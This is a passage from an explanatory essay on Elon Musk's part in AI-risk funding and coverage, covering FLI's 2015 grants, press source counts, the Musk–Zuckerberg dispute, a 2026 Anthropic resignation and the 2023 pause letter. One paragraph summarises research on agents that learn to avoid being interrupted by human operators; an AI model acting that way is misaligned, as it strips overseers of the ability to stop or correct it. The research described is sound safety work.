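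Only two of the 37 project titles contain the word "superintelligence", MIRI's and one on how people might develop it safely. The two projects together received $350,000, about 5% of the total. Bostrom's centre and a few other projects also dealt with very advanced AI, but most of the money went to more conventional work than Musk's remark about the demon might have suggested. It went to computer scientists working on reliability, explanation and ethics in systems much like the ones they already had.

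### Why Open Philanthropy added money

Open Philanthropy had grown out of a partnership between the foundation Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell. In March 2015 it made AI risk one of its priorities, and it was following FLI's competition closely because it was considering contributing. Its staff read the first-round applications with help from Dario Amodei, a technical adviser who also joined FLI's review panel and who now runs the AI company Anthropic. They concluded that $6 million would leave too many good proposals unfunded.

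They also had a more technical reason. Musk's money was capped at $6 million for the round and had to be paid in equal amounts of $2 million a year for three years. If FLI backed any project that lasted only a year or two, some of the money for the later years would go unused. Open Philanthropy's grant could fill the gaps. Its staff also persuaded several teams to spread shorter projects over a longer period so that Musk's money could cover them.

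Open Philanthropy cared at least as much about the field as about the individual projects. It feared that talented academics who lost out in the first competition of this kind would not return to the subject. It also hoped that contributing money would give it more influence over the process, and it did have some. Amodei argued for 11 proposals to go through to the second stage. Ten did, and four of those won grants.

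Its staff found that FLI had overstated the number of very strong proposals, and they saw a conflict in FLI both asking them for money and advising them on how much was needed. They also worried that more attention to AI risk might bring "counterproductive regulation", though on balance they expected the grants to make that less likely. Musk, by contrast, had said at MIT that he leaned towards regulatory oversight.

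Open Philanthropy was not an independent judge either. GiveWell disclosed that one applicant was a paid adviser to Open Philanthropy and that five had links to Bostrom's institute, where one of GiveWell's own analysts was a research associate. It also disclosed that MIRI's director shared a house with two more of its analysts. Daniel Dewey, who helped FLI run the competition, later joined Open Philanthropy and supplied many of the judgements in its review of the results. FLI staff read that review before publication. The review is still the most careful assessment of the programme, and its criticisms are more believable because Open Philanthropy had reason to be lenient.

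### What came of the grants

By the end of 2016 the grantees had published 43 peer-reviewed papers and organised or joined 87 workshops, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017). They produced another 33 papers in 2017, according to the institute's *2017 Annual Report* (2018).

Some of this work directly addressed the danger that Musk and Hawking had described. "Safely Interruptible Agents", by Stuart Armstrong of Bostrom's institute and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind, considers a system that learns from rewards but sometimes has to be stopped by a human operator. If being stopped reduces its reward, the system may learn to avoid it. The paper describes how to keep the interruptions from affecting what the system learns. The general press covered the paper, partly because DeepMind was involved.

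Other papers are harder to connect with AI safety. FLI's list for 2016 includes work on hash functions, counting the solutions of logical formulas, and privacy in a standard type of decision problem. FLI added a note to each explaining how it might help, for example by making guarantees about a system's behaviour easier to prove. That may be true, but Open Philanthropy, which didn't name anyone, had grown more worried that some researchers "nominally" addressed safety while continuing work they would have done anyway.

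Dewey thought four of the 37 projects were especially likely to help the field grow. Nine more seemed good enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself, and unlikely to have happened without the competition. But eight grants went to people in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most useful ways of doing good, and they would probably have done similar work anyway. At least some of the six policy and strategy projects would probably have gone ahead too. Dewey had not studied the projects in depth and had little confidence in these judgements. If they are roughly right, about a third of the grants did something valuable that would not have happened without the competition.

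Open Philanthropy judged its own contribution more critically. About eight projects had been below the cut-off when it decided to give, and after a year six of them were going fairly well and two were behind. Since FLI would have run the competition anyway, Open Philanthropy thought its money had made only a small difference to the wider benefits. By the same reasoning, Musk's money made a bigger difference, because nobody else had funded the competition when FLI announced it, and without him it would have started later, if at all.

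The programme also helped a few careers. Evans and Stefano Ermon of Stanford won grants again in 2018. Dewey went from helping to run the competition to overseeing Open Philanthropy's grants on AI risk. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute grew by a third in 2016, according to its *Annual Review 2016*, although the new centre can't have been the only reason.

The money's influence on government funding is less clear. Russell persuaded the NSF to publish a call for research on intelligent systems that monitor themselves, and some of its language was similar to FLI's. But the NSF official responsible had approached Russell partly because of the open letter, which Musk did not pay for. Open Philanthropy also suspected a link between the grants and a DARPA programme on "explainable" AI, the subject of Veloso's project, but had no specific evidence.

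Public and corporate money has since overtaken Musk's. The Alignment Project, a fund led by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has £27 million, of which OpenAI gave £5.6 million. When UK AISI announced 60 grantees from the first round, it reported more than 800 applications from 42 countries. FLI's 37 grants probably caused little of that growth, because AI became so much more powerful in the meantime.

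### Respectable research under Musk's name

The competition gave university researchers in 2015 a way into a subject that many of their colleagues associated with science fiction. It ran like any other grant competition, and applicants did not have to say they believed in superintelligence. Dietterich was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main learned society, and Veloso was a past president. Rossi, who led the organisation behind the field's main international conference, said in the July announcement that the programme "fills a gap" in research funding. Junior researchers could now point to all three if a head of department asked whether the work was serious.

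Open Philanthropy counted greater "perceived legitimacy" among the programme's benefits but did not know how large it was. The 300 applications are limited evidence of it, because academics apply for money of all kinds. Stronger evidence came from Asilomar in California, where FLI held a workshop for its grantees in January 2017, followed by a larger conference. The participants drew up 23 principles for AI that explicitly mention superintelligence and existential risk, which the 2015 letter had avoided. More than 1,200 AI researchers had signed them by the end of the year. Researchers had become more willing to put their names to such statements, and Tegmark thought the first conference and the grants had made this possible. But he was describing his own organisation's success, and AI had also advanced a good deal in those two years.

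The Future of Life Institute then felt able to devote its second round of grants entirely to AGI. It received applications from 181 teams for a total of $47 million, according to its *2018 Annual Report* (2019), and funded ten projects. One was on how to stop competing laboratories from cutting corners on safety ($224,747), and another was a theoretical study of how to control a universal AI ($276,000).

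The public heard much less about the researchers than about Musk. In January, the Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising* called the pledge an attempt "to help save the world – or so he thinks". When FLI announced the winners in July, the headlines included *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*, on a press report reposted by Oxford Martin School, and one in Business Insider, *These are the research projects Elon Musk is funding*, which added that the aim was to keep AI from becoming evil. The research covered by these headlines included Veloso's work on robots that were learning to describe their trips around a building. Tegmark complained that the Terminator "distracts from the real issues" in the week that a new Terminator film opened.

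Like journalists, the organizations involved emphasized Musk. Oxford named him in the headline of its statement and mentioned Open Philanthropy only in the text. CSER (2015) had credited the pledge to "CSER advisor Elon Musk", and FLI called the competition "our Elon-funded grants program". All three had good reason to advertise a famous donor, who could attract applicants and other donors, but they also encouraged people to see the research as Musk's project.

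FLI and the press gave opposite accounts of who influenced whom. In FLI's version, the researchers agreed that safety mattered, and their agreement "moved" Musk to give. Fortune (2015) began with the fears of Hawking, Gates and Musk and presented the grants as the result. The Christian Science Monitor wrote that the money would go to "like-minded researchers", as if they had adopted Musk's opinion.

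The dates support FLI on the narrow point, since Musk made his pledge four days after the letter appeared. But he had been voicing concern about AI in public since the previous summer, so the letter can't have been the source of it. More likely, the Puerto Rico conference and the letter showed him that established scientists were willing to do the work. Bostrom's account was closer to the newspapers' than to FLI's. He said in Oxford's statement that there had been much talk about the future of AI, and that "Elon - characteristically - decided to actually do something about it."

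## Who got the press attention when entrepreneurs and scientists warned together?

When FLI announced its grants in 2015, the winners were mostly university researchers, but the headlines named Musk. A few headlines are weak evidence about the press as a whole, but several teams have since counted whom journalists quote or mention in articles about AI. In most of these counts, technology companies get far more space than universities, and Musk gets an unusual amount for one person. But most of the company sources were promoting AI, and none of the teams counted separately who was quoted on AI risk.

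### Six British outlets in 2018

In *An Industry-Led Debate*, published by the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, Brennen and Nielsen examined eight months of reporting on AI in six mainstream British news outlets. They classified each article by topic and by the sector its sources came from, and studied how the articles portrayed the technology. Researchers still cite this early count.

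Nearly 60% of the articles were about new industry products, announcements or initiatives, with products ranging from smartphones and running shoes to sex robots. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice the share from academia and six times the share from government. Most of the industry sources were chief executives or other senior managers. Right-leaning outlets wrote more about economics and geopolitics, and left-leaning ones more about ethics and discrimination.

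The Oxford Internet Institute's press release, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018), puts industry's share at a third of articles. But Nielsen's later review of the research, *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, puts it at a third of "unique sources". If that means the researchers counted each person once, the figure can't show how often reporters went back to the same few celebrities.

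Musk appeared in 12% of the articles in the study, but those mentions need not concern AI risk. An article about Tesla's self-driving software would count as much as one about human extinction. The institute's key findings include no matching figure for Hawking or Russell, so they can't show whether Musk took coverage away from the scientists who shared his concern.

Industry's large share did not mean that warnings dominated the news, because an executive who called AI dangerous was an exception. Brennen and Nielsen found that coverage often amplified companies' "self-interested assertions" about AI's value and presented AI as a solution to problems as different as cancer and coffee delivery.

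Some critics think the press gives the danger too much space. Nielsen cites the independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who argues that journalists emphasize possible extinction and so divert attention from present harms such as discrimination. Nielsen accepts that such articles exist, but Saba Rebecca Brause and her co-authors reviewed 30 studies and found that coverage was largely positive and treated AI mainly as an economic matter. People may remember the frightening stories even if they are a small part of what newspapers print.

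### Counts from 2022 to 2026

The German press gave scientists more equal attention. In *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?*, Lüders, Promies and colleagues collected 905 articles on text-generating AI from ten German newspapers and magazines, published between November 2022 and April 2024. Software identified personal names, and a human coder then classified the people quoted. The coder found 1,247 speakers who commented on the technology, counting each person once per article. Of these, 30.1% came from business and 29.8% from science, while only 12% were politicians.

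The balance was less even when Lüders and colleagues compared the speakers' expertise. Among those with some relevant expertise, about 41% knew how to build AI systems, and most of them worked for companies. Only about 20% had a researcher's knowledge of how the systems work. Another 25% offered moral judgements, and about half of that group were scientists. Readers would therefore have encountered plenty of academics, but often as commentators on ethics who were less able to check companies' claims about their own products. The team acknowledged that the coding of expertise was the least reliable part of the study.

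Musk appeared 33 times in the German sample and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, 32 times. Few other people appeared more than once, but Musk still accounted for under 3% of the speakers.

The New York Times relied much more heavily on company sources. Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, found that 67% of the people it quoted in AI articles from January to March 2024 worked in commercial technology. She also noticed that reporters tended to call company insiders "experts" and to present academics and campaigners as sceptics, whatever they were saying. One article covered a court's dismissal of a lawsuit that Musk's company X had brought against a group that researches online hate, but the reporter turned from the group's right to do research to Musk's other lawsuits. Barakat does not state how many articles she analysed, and her employer campaigns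 on the politics of technology, so her percentages should be treated with some caution.

The largest recent count comes from CARMA, a firm that measures media coverage for corporate clients. In *Perceptions of AI*, Sanchis (2026) analysed 6,006 articles published in 45 countries and territories in the first half of 2026. Chief executives made up 30% of the commentators, other senior executives 25% and academics 14%. The report's summary gives the chief executives' share as "almost half", which matches neither the 30% nor the combined 55%. Among ten ranked AI chief executives, Musk received 30% of the attention, Altman 28% and Dario Amodei of Anthropic 17%.

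By then Musk was in the news largely as a businessman. Sanchis describes coverage of xAI's merger with SpaceX, regulators' complaints about xAI's chatbot Grok, and Musk's influence on debates over governance. She mentions warnings of catastrophe only in Amodei's case, and attributes his rise mainly to Anthropic's public fights with the American government. Anthropic had talked about safety for years before those fights, with much less coverage.

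| Study | Industry | Academia | Musk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brennen and Nielsen, six British outlets | 33% of sources | About 17% of sources | Mentioned in 12% of articles |
| Lüders and colleagues, ten German titles, 2022 to 2024 | 30% of speakers | 30% of speakers | 2.6% of speakers |
| Barakat, The New York Times, early 2024 | 67% of people quoted | Part of the remaining 33% | No figure |
| Sanchis, 45 markets, early 2026 | 55% of commentators | 14% of commentators | 30% of attention among ten chief executives |

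These percentages don't form a trend, because the teams counted different things in different countries. They also cover all kinds of AI news, so someone would have to pick out the articles about AI risk and count again to learn who gets quoted in them.

### Musk, Zuckerberg and the governors

A single episode can show what happens to an argument when a second celebrity objects to it, which the counts can't. On 15 July 2017 Musk spoke to American state governors at a National Governors Association meeting in Rhode Island. Brian Sandoval, the governor of Nevada, asked him whether robots would take everybody's jobs. Musk answered with a warning nobody had asked for, as he had at MIT three years earlier. He called AI "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization", according to the transcript in e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor's Interview*.

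This time Musk also argued for regulating AI before it caused harm, because he said acting afterwards would be too late. Governments, he said, normally regulate an industry only after bad things have happened, the public has protested and years have passed. He thought society could survive this delay with cars, aircraft and drugs, because their failures harm some people but not civilisation as a whole.

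His second step was to argue that competition keeps any company from slowing down alone. A company that holds back from building AI expects its rivals to "crush" it, so it builds too, and its shareholders ask why it isn't going faster. Musk therefore wanted a regulator that could make all of them pause until it was satisfied that continuing was safe. He said that his own businesses already answered to such agencies, and that hardly anyone would want to abolish the one that oversees aircraft makers. He had hedged at MIT, but now he wanted regulation "pronto".

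KPBS's *Elon Musk Warns Governors* (2017) reported that some governors doubted the wisdom of regulating a technology still in development. Musk replied that the government should first gain "insight" into the state of research. AI researchers objected too. Pedro Domingos, a machine learning researcher at the University of Washington, responded on Twitter on 17 July with "One word: sigh", a post reproduced in eTeknix's *Musk*. He told *Wired* that he and others had tried without success to teach Musk the difference between real and imaginary dangers.

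The story grew when another billionaire, Facebook head Mark Zuckerberg, joined in while answering viewers' questions on a live video on Sunday 23 July. IBTimes UK's *Mark Zuckerberg calls Elon Musk's 'doomsday' warnings about artificial intelligence 'irresponsible'* reported that one viewer mentioned a recent interview in which Musk had called AI his largest fear. In his best-known lines, which did not name Musk, Zuckerberg said he didn't understand "naysayers" who "try to drum up these doomsday scenarios", and that this was "really negative and in some ways I actually think it is pretty irresponsible".

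IBTimes UK's *Billionaire bun fight* quotes him as saying that anyone arguing against AI was "arguing against safer cars". According to SlashGear's *Billionaire AI Battle* (2017), he also said that people can use any technology for good or bad and need to be careful about what they build.

Two days later a Twitter user tagged Musk in a post about these remarks. Musk answered, "I've talked to Mark about this. His understanding of the subject is limited." SiliconANGLE (2017) noted that he did not explain what Zuckerberg had failed to understand. When another user asked him for a well-written blog post with strong arguments, Musk replied that a movie on the subject was coming soon. *Elon Musk Just Dissed Mark Zuckerberg's Understanding of Artificial Intelligence* (Samuelson, 2017) opens with the words "Popcorn, please" and includes that exchange.

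The two men had not contradicted each other on the main point. Someone can want both safer cars and an agency to inspect AI, just as people want both aeroplanes and aviation safety rules. Zuckerberg agreed that developers had to be careful. The disagreement was, or should have been, about whether companies racing each other would be careful without a regulator to make them. Neither man asked the other about this, and reporters didn't ask them either.

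Press coverage dropped Musk's argument about competition almost at once. KPBS's report on the speech, Samuelson's article and AFP's *Musk, Zuckerberg duel over artificial intelligence* (2017) all omit it. AFP gave one sentence to the case for regulating early and more space to Musk's fear that people would become house cats to a superior machine. It quoted no scientist. Vanian's longer article, *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk's View of Artificial Intelligence… Again* (2017), also left out the race between companies, but it quoted Domingos's remark to *Wired* and described Zuckerberg's follow-up post, which praised AI's promise in healthcare and mentioned a prize-winning Facebook paper.

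Other outlets treated the exchange as a fight. Solon (2017), in *Killer robots?*, described how Zuckerberg and Musk "escalate" a row. A BBC summary reprinted by VentureBeat presented them as representing two groups, one expecting AI's benefits to outweigh its harms and the other fearing that it could destroy humanity. This framing made Musk the spokesman for Russell and Zuckerberg for Domingos, though all four said different things.

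A few reporters did ask scientists for their views. Burch (2017), in *Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg's Artificial Intelligence Divide*, interviewed Sameer Singh, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Irvine, who thought Musk was "definitely too negative". But even there, the scientist was asked to judge a disagreement between two businessmen. Almost a year later, Metz (2018) still framed the debate as a dispute between the two men in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*. Metz traced it back to a dinner at Zuckerberg's home in November 2014, less than a month after Musk's remark about the demon. Zuckerberg had invited Musk and two leading researchers from Facebook's AI laboratory.

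The quarrel brought AI risk to the attention of people who would never have read about a governors' meeting, but they learned very little about why the two rich men disagreed.

### An unknown employee in September 2026

Nine years later, a warning from an almost unknown researcher spread much more widely. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, 27, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. Coxon wrote that the two companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He also wrote that those who develop the technology "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. He hoped that American laboratories would agree to pace their work, and thought that preventing a global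 race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* described him as a "low-level" employee who had been at Anthropic for four months, and put his audience on X at 142 million views. *I Agree With Jacob*, by the technology blogger paddo (2026), put the number at 169 million by 13 September. X counts each time it shows a post, so the figure doesn't measure how many people read it or agreed. It is still far higher than the 6.1 million views for Jan Leike's complaint about OpenAI's neglect of safety when he left the company in May 2024, though Leike was far more senior.

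Coxon's colleagues made the story bigger. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Amodei then said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

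Many people took Hubinger's post for either a terrible communications blunder or calculated "fear marketing", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market flotation that could value it at $2 trillion. Coxon had already written that the fear was "not a marketing stunt" and that executives usually soften their language for the press and sound more frightened in private. Telling investors that the company has no plan for controlling its future product would be an odd way to sell shares, though a sceptic could answer that the admission also makes the product sound immensely powerful.

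In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, published in Fortune, Lichtenberg (2026) argued that this warning spread when earlier ones hadn't because the audience had changed. Data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI, had become deeply unpopular. Pollsters dated the turn in opinion to February and March 2026. By September, 64% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said that building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about their electricity bills. At least 71% opposed having a data centre nearby. This hostility did not exist when the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI risk.

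Lichtenberg adds a less flattering possibility, the "availability cascade" described by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein. People find a claim more plausible because they keep seeing it, so they repeat it, and others then see it more often. An early burst of attention, perhaps from a quirk of the platform's algorithm, can start a cascade. Cascades can spread false claims as well as true ones, so 169 million views are no evidence that Coxon was right.

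The data centre explanation fits the timing, but it does not explain the response to an open letter in July 2026, months after public opinion had turned hostile. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies, some of them much more eminent than Coxon, asked the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. They included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist. By Lichtenberg's own account, the letter did not produce the immediate response from both parties that Coxon got.

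What Coxon said probably mattered more than Lichtenberg allows. Lichtenberg calls Leike's resignation post "nearly identical", but in the line he quotes, Leike complains that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", which is a grievance about priorities at work. Coxon wrote that the technology could kill everyone within a few years and that its makers knew it, which is easier to grasp and much harder to ignore. Axios credited his "tone and timing", and he wrote shortly after OpenAI's models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

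Coxon's background may also have helped, although he wasn't famous. He had worked at both companies he accused, and *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he told Axios he had left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested. An outsider posting the same seven messages would have lacked both advantages. But Leike was also an insider, so inside knowledge can't explain why Coxon's audience was about 28 times larger. Hubinger's support is a more plausible explanation, because he still worked for the company and was confirming the charge against it.

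Within about two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders, who had already proposed a ban on superintelligence, was preparing a briefing for other senators. Coxon started this without being famous, but reporters still turned to famous people to show that his view was common. Axios supported it with estimates of the probability of disaster from Hinton, Amodei and Musk.

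## What happened when Musk signed the 2023 pause letter alongside AI scientists?

Eight years after its mild letter on research priorities, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published a far more demanding one, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It is dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and the press reported it a week later. The signatories wanted a public and verifiable pause of at least six months in training anything more powerful than GPT-4, and they wanted it to include every key developer. They wanted governments to impose the pause if the laboratories would not agree to it quickly.

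The signatories wanted AI laboratories and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety rules strict enough to make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Companies could keep improving their existing systems. The signatories also wanted governments to set up AI regulators, track large concentrations of computing power, make developers liable for harm and fund safety research.

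Musk had given American governors much of the letter's reasoning in 2017, but most reporters left it out of their coverage. The signatories described laboratories "locked in an out-of-control race". The Future of Life Institute added in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it believed the companies would like a pause themselves but might feel pressure to keep up with each other.

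The letter also mixed near dangers with distant ones. In four consecutive questions, the signatories asked whether to let machines spread propaganda, to automate away all the jobs, to develop minds that might replace humans, and to risk losing control of civilisation. They wrote that nobody should leave such decisions to "unelected tech leaders", although Musk, who signed the letter, was one himself.

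### Scientists on the list, Musk in the headlines

FLI's staff wrote the letter in consultation with Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of several non-profits. Bengio, a deep learning pioneer at the University of Montreal, has won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The other signatories first saw the text when FLI asked them to sign, and Tegmark, FLI's president, said that Musk had no role in drafting it. The list reprinted in EMSNow's *Open Letter from Technologists with Plea to Pause AI Training* places Bengio and Russell before Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

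Journalists mostly reversed that order. Reuters named only Musk in its headline, *Elon Musk and others urge AI pause, citing 'risks to society'*. Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, listed four more founders and chief executives before adding that Bengio "signed too". Gizmodo's *500 Top Technologists and Elon Musk Demand Immediate Pause* listed Musk separately from the technologists and named Russell only in the line below. Even the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, used the title *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause* when it posted its managing director's comments on the letter.

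There were exceptions. Computing's *1000 researchers, CEOs* and Hendrix's (2023) *AI Researchers, Executives Call for Pause on Training New Systems* put researchers first and named nobody. Only one of these seven headlines named a scientist, *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, and it came from Mila, the institute Bengio founded. Seven headlines are a small sample. Still, two scientists had advised on the text and Musk hadn't, so anyone who read only the headlines got a poor idea of where the letter came from.

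FLI also had trouble with the list of signatories. Someone shared the letter on social media before the planned release, and pranksters added names. Hendrix reported that FLI had to remove fake signatures for Sam Altman and Bill Gates, who opposed the pause, and that a massage therapist called John Wick, after the film assassin, was still listed. Yann LeCun's signature was also fake, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, although he had signed FLI's letter in 2015. FLI then began checking each new signatory. The letter eventually collected more than 31,000 signatures.

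### Was FLI "primarily funded" by Musk?

Musk was a donor to FLI as well as a signatory. In its first story, on 29 March, Reuters wrote that FLI was "primarily funded by the Musk Foundation", along with the charity Founders Pledge and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Reuters cited the European Union's transparency register, in which organisations that lobby EU institutions declare their funding. Two days later, Reuters repeated the claim in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

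Reuters then corrected the second story. In the corrected version, Coulter (2023) calls the Musk Foundation "a major donor", and a note at the top explains that it is not the primary one. The headline still has the words "Musk-backed campaign". The Malaysian newspaper The Star still has the old wording of the second story on its website, and the financial news site Kitco still has "primarily funded" in its copy of the first.

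The Musk Foundation gave FLI €3,531,696 (about $4.2 million at the time) in 2021, which made it the largest donor listed, PC Gamer reported. That same year, FLI received a far larger gift in cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. The tax filings on ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* page and FLI's own accounts do not include either man's name, but they show how abruptly its finances changed.

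| Year | Donations and grants received | Spending, including grants to others | Net assets at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 to 2020, total | $13.5 million | $11.1 million | $2.4 million |
| 2021 | $670.5 million | $16.1 million | $537.1 million |
| 2022 | $0.02 million | $379.0 million | $11.6 million |
| 2023 | $4.9 million | $16.3 million | $1.2 million |
| 2024 | $21.1 million | $17.4 million | $5.1 million |
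| 2025 | $45.2 million | $46.2 million | $4.3 million |

Musk's 2021 gift to the Future of Life Institute (FLI) was about 0.6% of what it received that year. Adding his full $10 million pledge from 2015 would raise his share to only about 2% of that year's total. Most of the rest must have come from Buterin, since FLI's *Finances* describes him as "our largest donor by far".

FLI could not spend the full $670.5 million. It lost $123.6 million selling assets in 2021 and, according to Future of Life Institute accounts, another $150.8 million on investments in 2022. It also gave $372.7 million to other organisations in 2022, and began 2023, the year of the pause letter, with $11.6 million. The 2023 accounts do not identify the donors, but even if Musk had given all the money that came in that year, it would have covered less than a third of FLI's spending. Almost all the rest came from reserves,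 which were probably left over from Buterin's gift.

Buterin's gift probably still pays for most of FLI's work. FLI says it covers the gap between its income and spending from funds that act as an endowment. FLI's *Financial Statements* for 2025 show that $45.2 million of its $45.4 million in revenue came from the Lightcone Foundation, a non-profit whose board includes FLI's executive director. The accounts do not show that Lightcone's money came from Buterin, but no other known gift to FLI is nearly large enough to be the source.

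"Primarily funded by Musk" would have been roughly true in 2015, when his pledge paid for most of FLI's first grants, but it was badly out of date by 2023. FLI now refuses donations from companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, and names Musk's among them, though this rule alone would not exclude a gift from his foundation. FLI also says that Buterin has no formal or informal role in its decisions, which fits with his publicly distancing himself from the organisation in March 2026.

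Musk would still have been part of the story if FLI's funding had been described correctly. He had paid for its first grant programme, he was still giving it millions six years later, and he had signed its letter. Hendrix called FLI "funded and advised by Elon Musk", which was accurate and made no claim about who gave most. The error made the letter look like something Musk had paid for, when he was one donor among many and had not written it.

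### The researchers who objected to being cited

FLI supported the letter's first sentence with a footnote citing a dozen works, including books by Bostrom, Russell and Tegmark. It also cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper in which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell argued that companies were building ever larger language models without considering the harm. All four objected to the letter within days, as did Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, who had co-written another of the cited papers.

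Mitchell, who had helped lead Google's work on AI ethics and by then worked at the AI company Hugging Face, thought it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4". She also told Coulter that the letter took many questionable ideas for granted, and that some people did not have the privilege of ignoring "active harms right now".

In a joint statement, the four authors accepted several of the letter's recommendations. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes them as saying they had proposed some of these in 2021, such as watermarks to distinguish real from synthetic media. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" about imaginary digital minds overshadowed the sensible parts. According to the summary in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, they wanted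 regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and the exploitation of workers.

On Twitter, Bender explained the charge of hype. She was glad that the signatories asked about propaganda, but she thought their other questions would help the companies "building this stuff sell it". A warning that a product might outsmart humanity is also a claim that it is extraordinarily powerful. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, also expected the letter to benefit the companies it was supposed to regulate.

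None of these objections depends on Musk. Bender and her co-authors had published their view of the risks two years earlier, and they would surely have disliked the letter even if only Bengio and Russell had signed it. Their statement criticised FLI as a "longtermist" organisation, one that gives great moral weight to the distant future. In the passage Axbom (2023) reproduces, they were "not surprised" that such an organisation had produced the letter, but "dismayed" by how many computing professionals had signed it.

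Mitchell came closer to the question of money when she said the letter's account of AI "benefits the supporters of FLI". She was complaining about whose priorities the letter served, and she didn't name Musk. But many people read her remark in a story whose headline called the campaign "Musk-backed" and which, before it was corrected, described FLI as mainly funded by him, so it was easy to take the remark as an accusation against him.

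According to the uncorrected Reuters story, Dori-Hacohen agreed with some points in the letter but disliked how FLI had used her work. Her paper argued that existing AI could worsen the dangers of climate change and nuclear war without reaching human-level intelligence. She also criticised Musk personally, calling it "pretty rich" that he had signed a warning about propaganda when misinformation had reportedly increased on Twitter since he bought it. Twitter was also about to charge researchers for data, which she said had already affected her laboratory. Her complaint about Musk as the owner of Twitter was fair, but it has no bearing on whether laboratories should have paused.

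Other people suspected that Musk wanted to hold back a competitor. He had co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, and he was launching xAI at about the time he signed. In *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, the computer scientist Spinellis pointed out that a limit set at the level of GPT-4 would stop OpenAI while allowing everyone behind it to catch up, including companies whose employees had signed. The limit would have had that effect whatever the motives of Musk and the other signatories were.

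Other critics considered AI too useful to stop. Andrew Ng, another pioneer of deep learning, called the moratorium "a terrible idea" because AI was helping people in education, healthcare and food. He added that only governments could enforce it and that they did not understand the technology. The letter's opponents therefore disagreed with one another at least as much as with FLI. Bender objected that the signatories exaggerated what AI could do, while Ng objected that a pause would hold AI back.

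### FLI's replies

Tegmark found the suspicion about Musk "quite hilarious" and told Coulter that the letter was "not about one company". He did not explain why a limit at GPT-4 wouldn't help OpenAI's rivals. In its published answers, FLI considered only whether other countries could catch up, and dismissed that possibility because six months would be too short. The same reasoning would apply to rival companies if they were more than six months behind OpenAI, but FLI did not show that they were.

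FLI had a better answer to Mitchell's question about what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. It proposed measuring the total computation used to train a system, which most researchers considered a reasonable stand-in for its power. Governments or companies could then set a threshold. When critics said it ignored present harms, FLI replied that discrimination, misinformation and environmental damage also deserved attention, and said it supported the European Union's AI Act.

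Tegmark defended the disputed citations by saying that FLI claimed only that the people it cited endorsed "that sentence", not the whole letter. This defence doesn't work for the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, because the sentence citing it is about the risks of AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence", a phrase its four authors rejected in their joint statement. FLI could have cited the paper for the narrower claim that large language models do harm.

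Some signatories defended the letter while admitting its faults. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus said it wasn't perfect but "the spirit is right", and complained that the big companies were becoming more secretive. Dan Hendrycks, whose work the letter also cited, stood by the letter and thought it sensible to prepare for unlikely disasters. FLI accepted that not all signatories fully agreed with the letter. Signing it was stronger evidence of worry than signing the 2015 letter, but didn't mean that the person expected human extinction.

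The laboratories did not pause, but officials did respond. Jones (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, reported that twelve members of the European Parliament, "spurred on" by the letter, had called for rules on the large models behind products like ChatGPT and for an international summit. A US Senate subcommittee discussed the letter at a hearing, and the leaders of three international standards bodies cited it. Jones was writing for FLI and naturally chose the successes, but they show that Musk's name in the headlines did not stop politicians from taking up the subject. It is impossible to tell whether they would have given as much attention to Bengio and Russell alone.

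### A single sentence in May

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety, a Californian non-profit that Hendrycks directs, published the statement on extinction that Gates signed. It was a single 22-word sentence, and more than 350 people signed it, with scientists at the top of the list.

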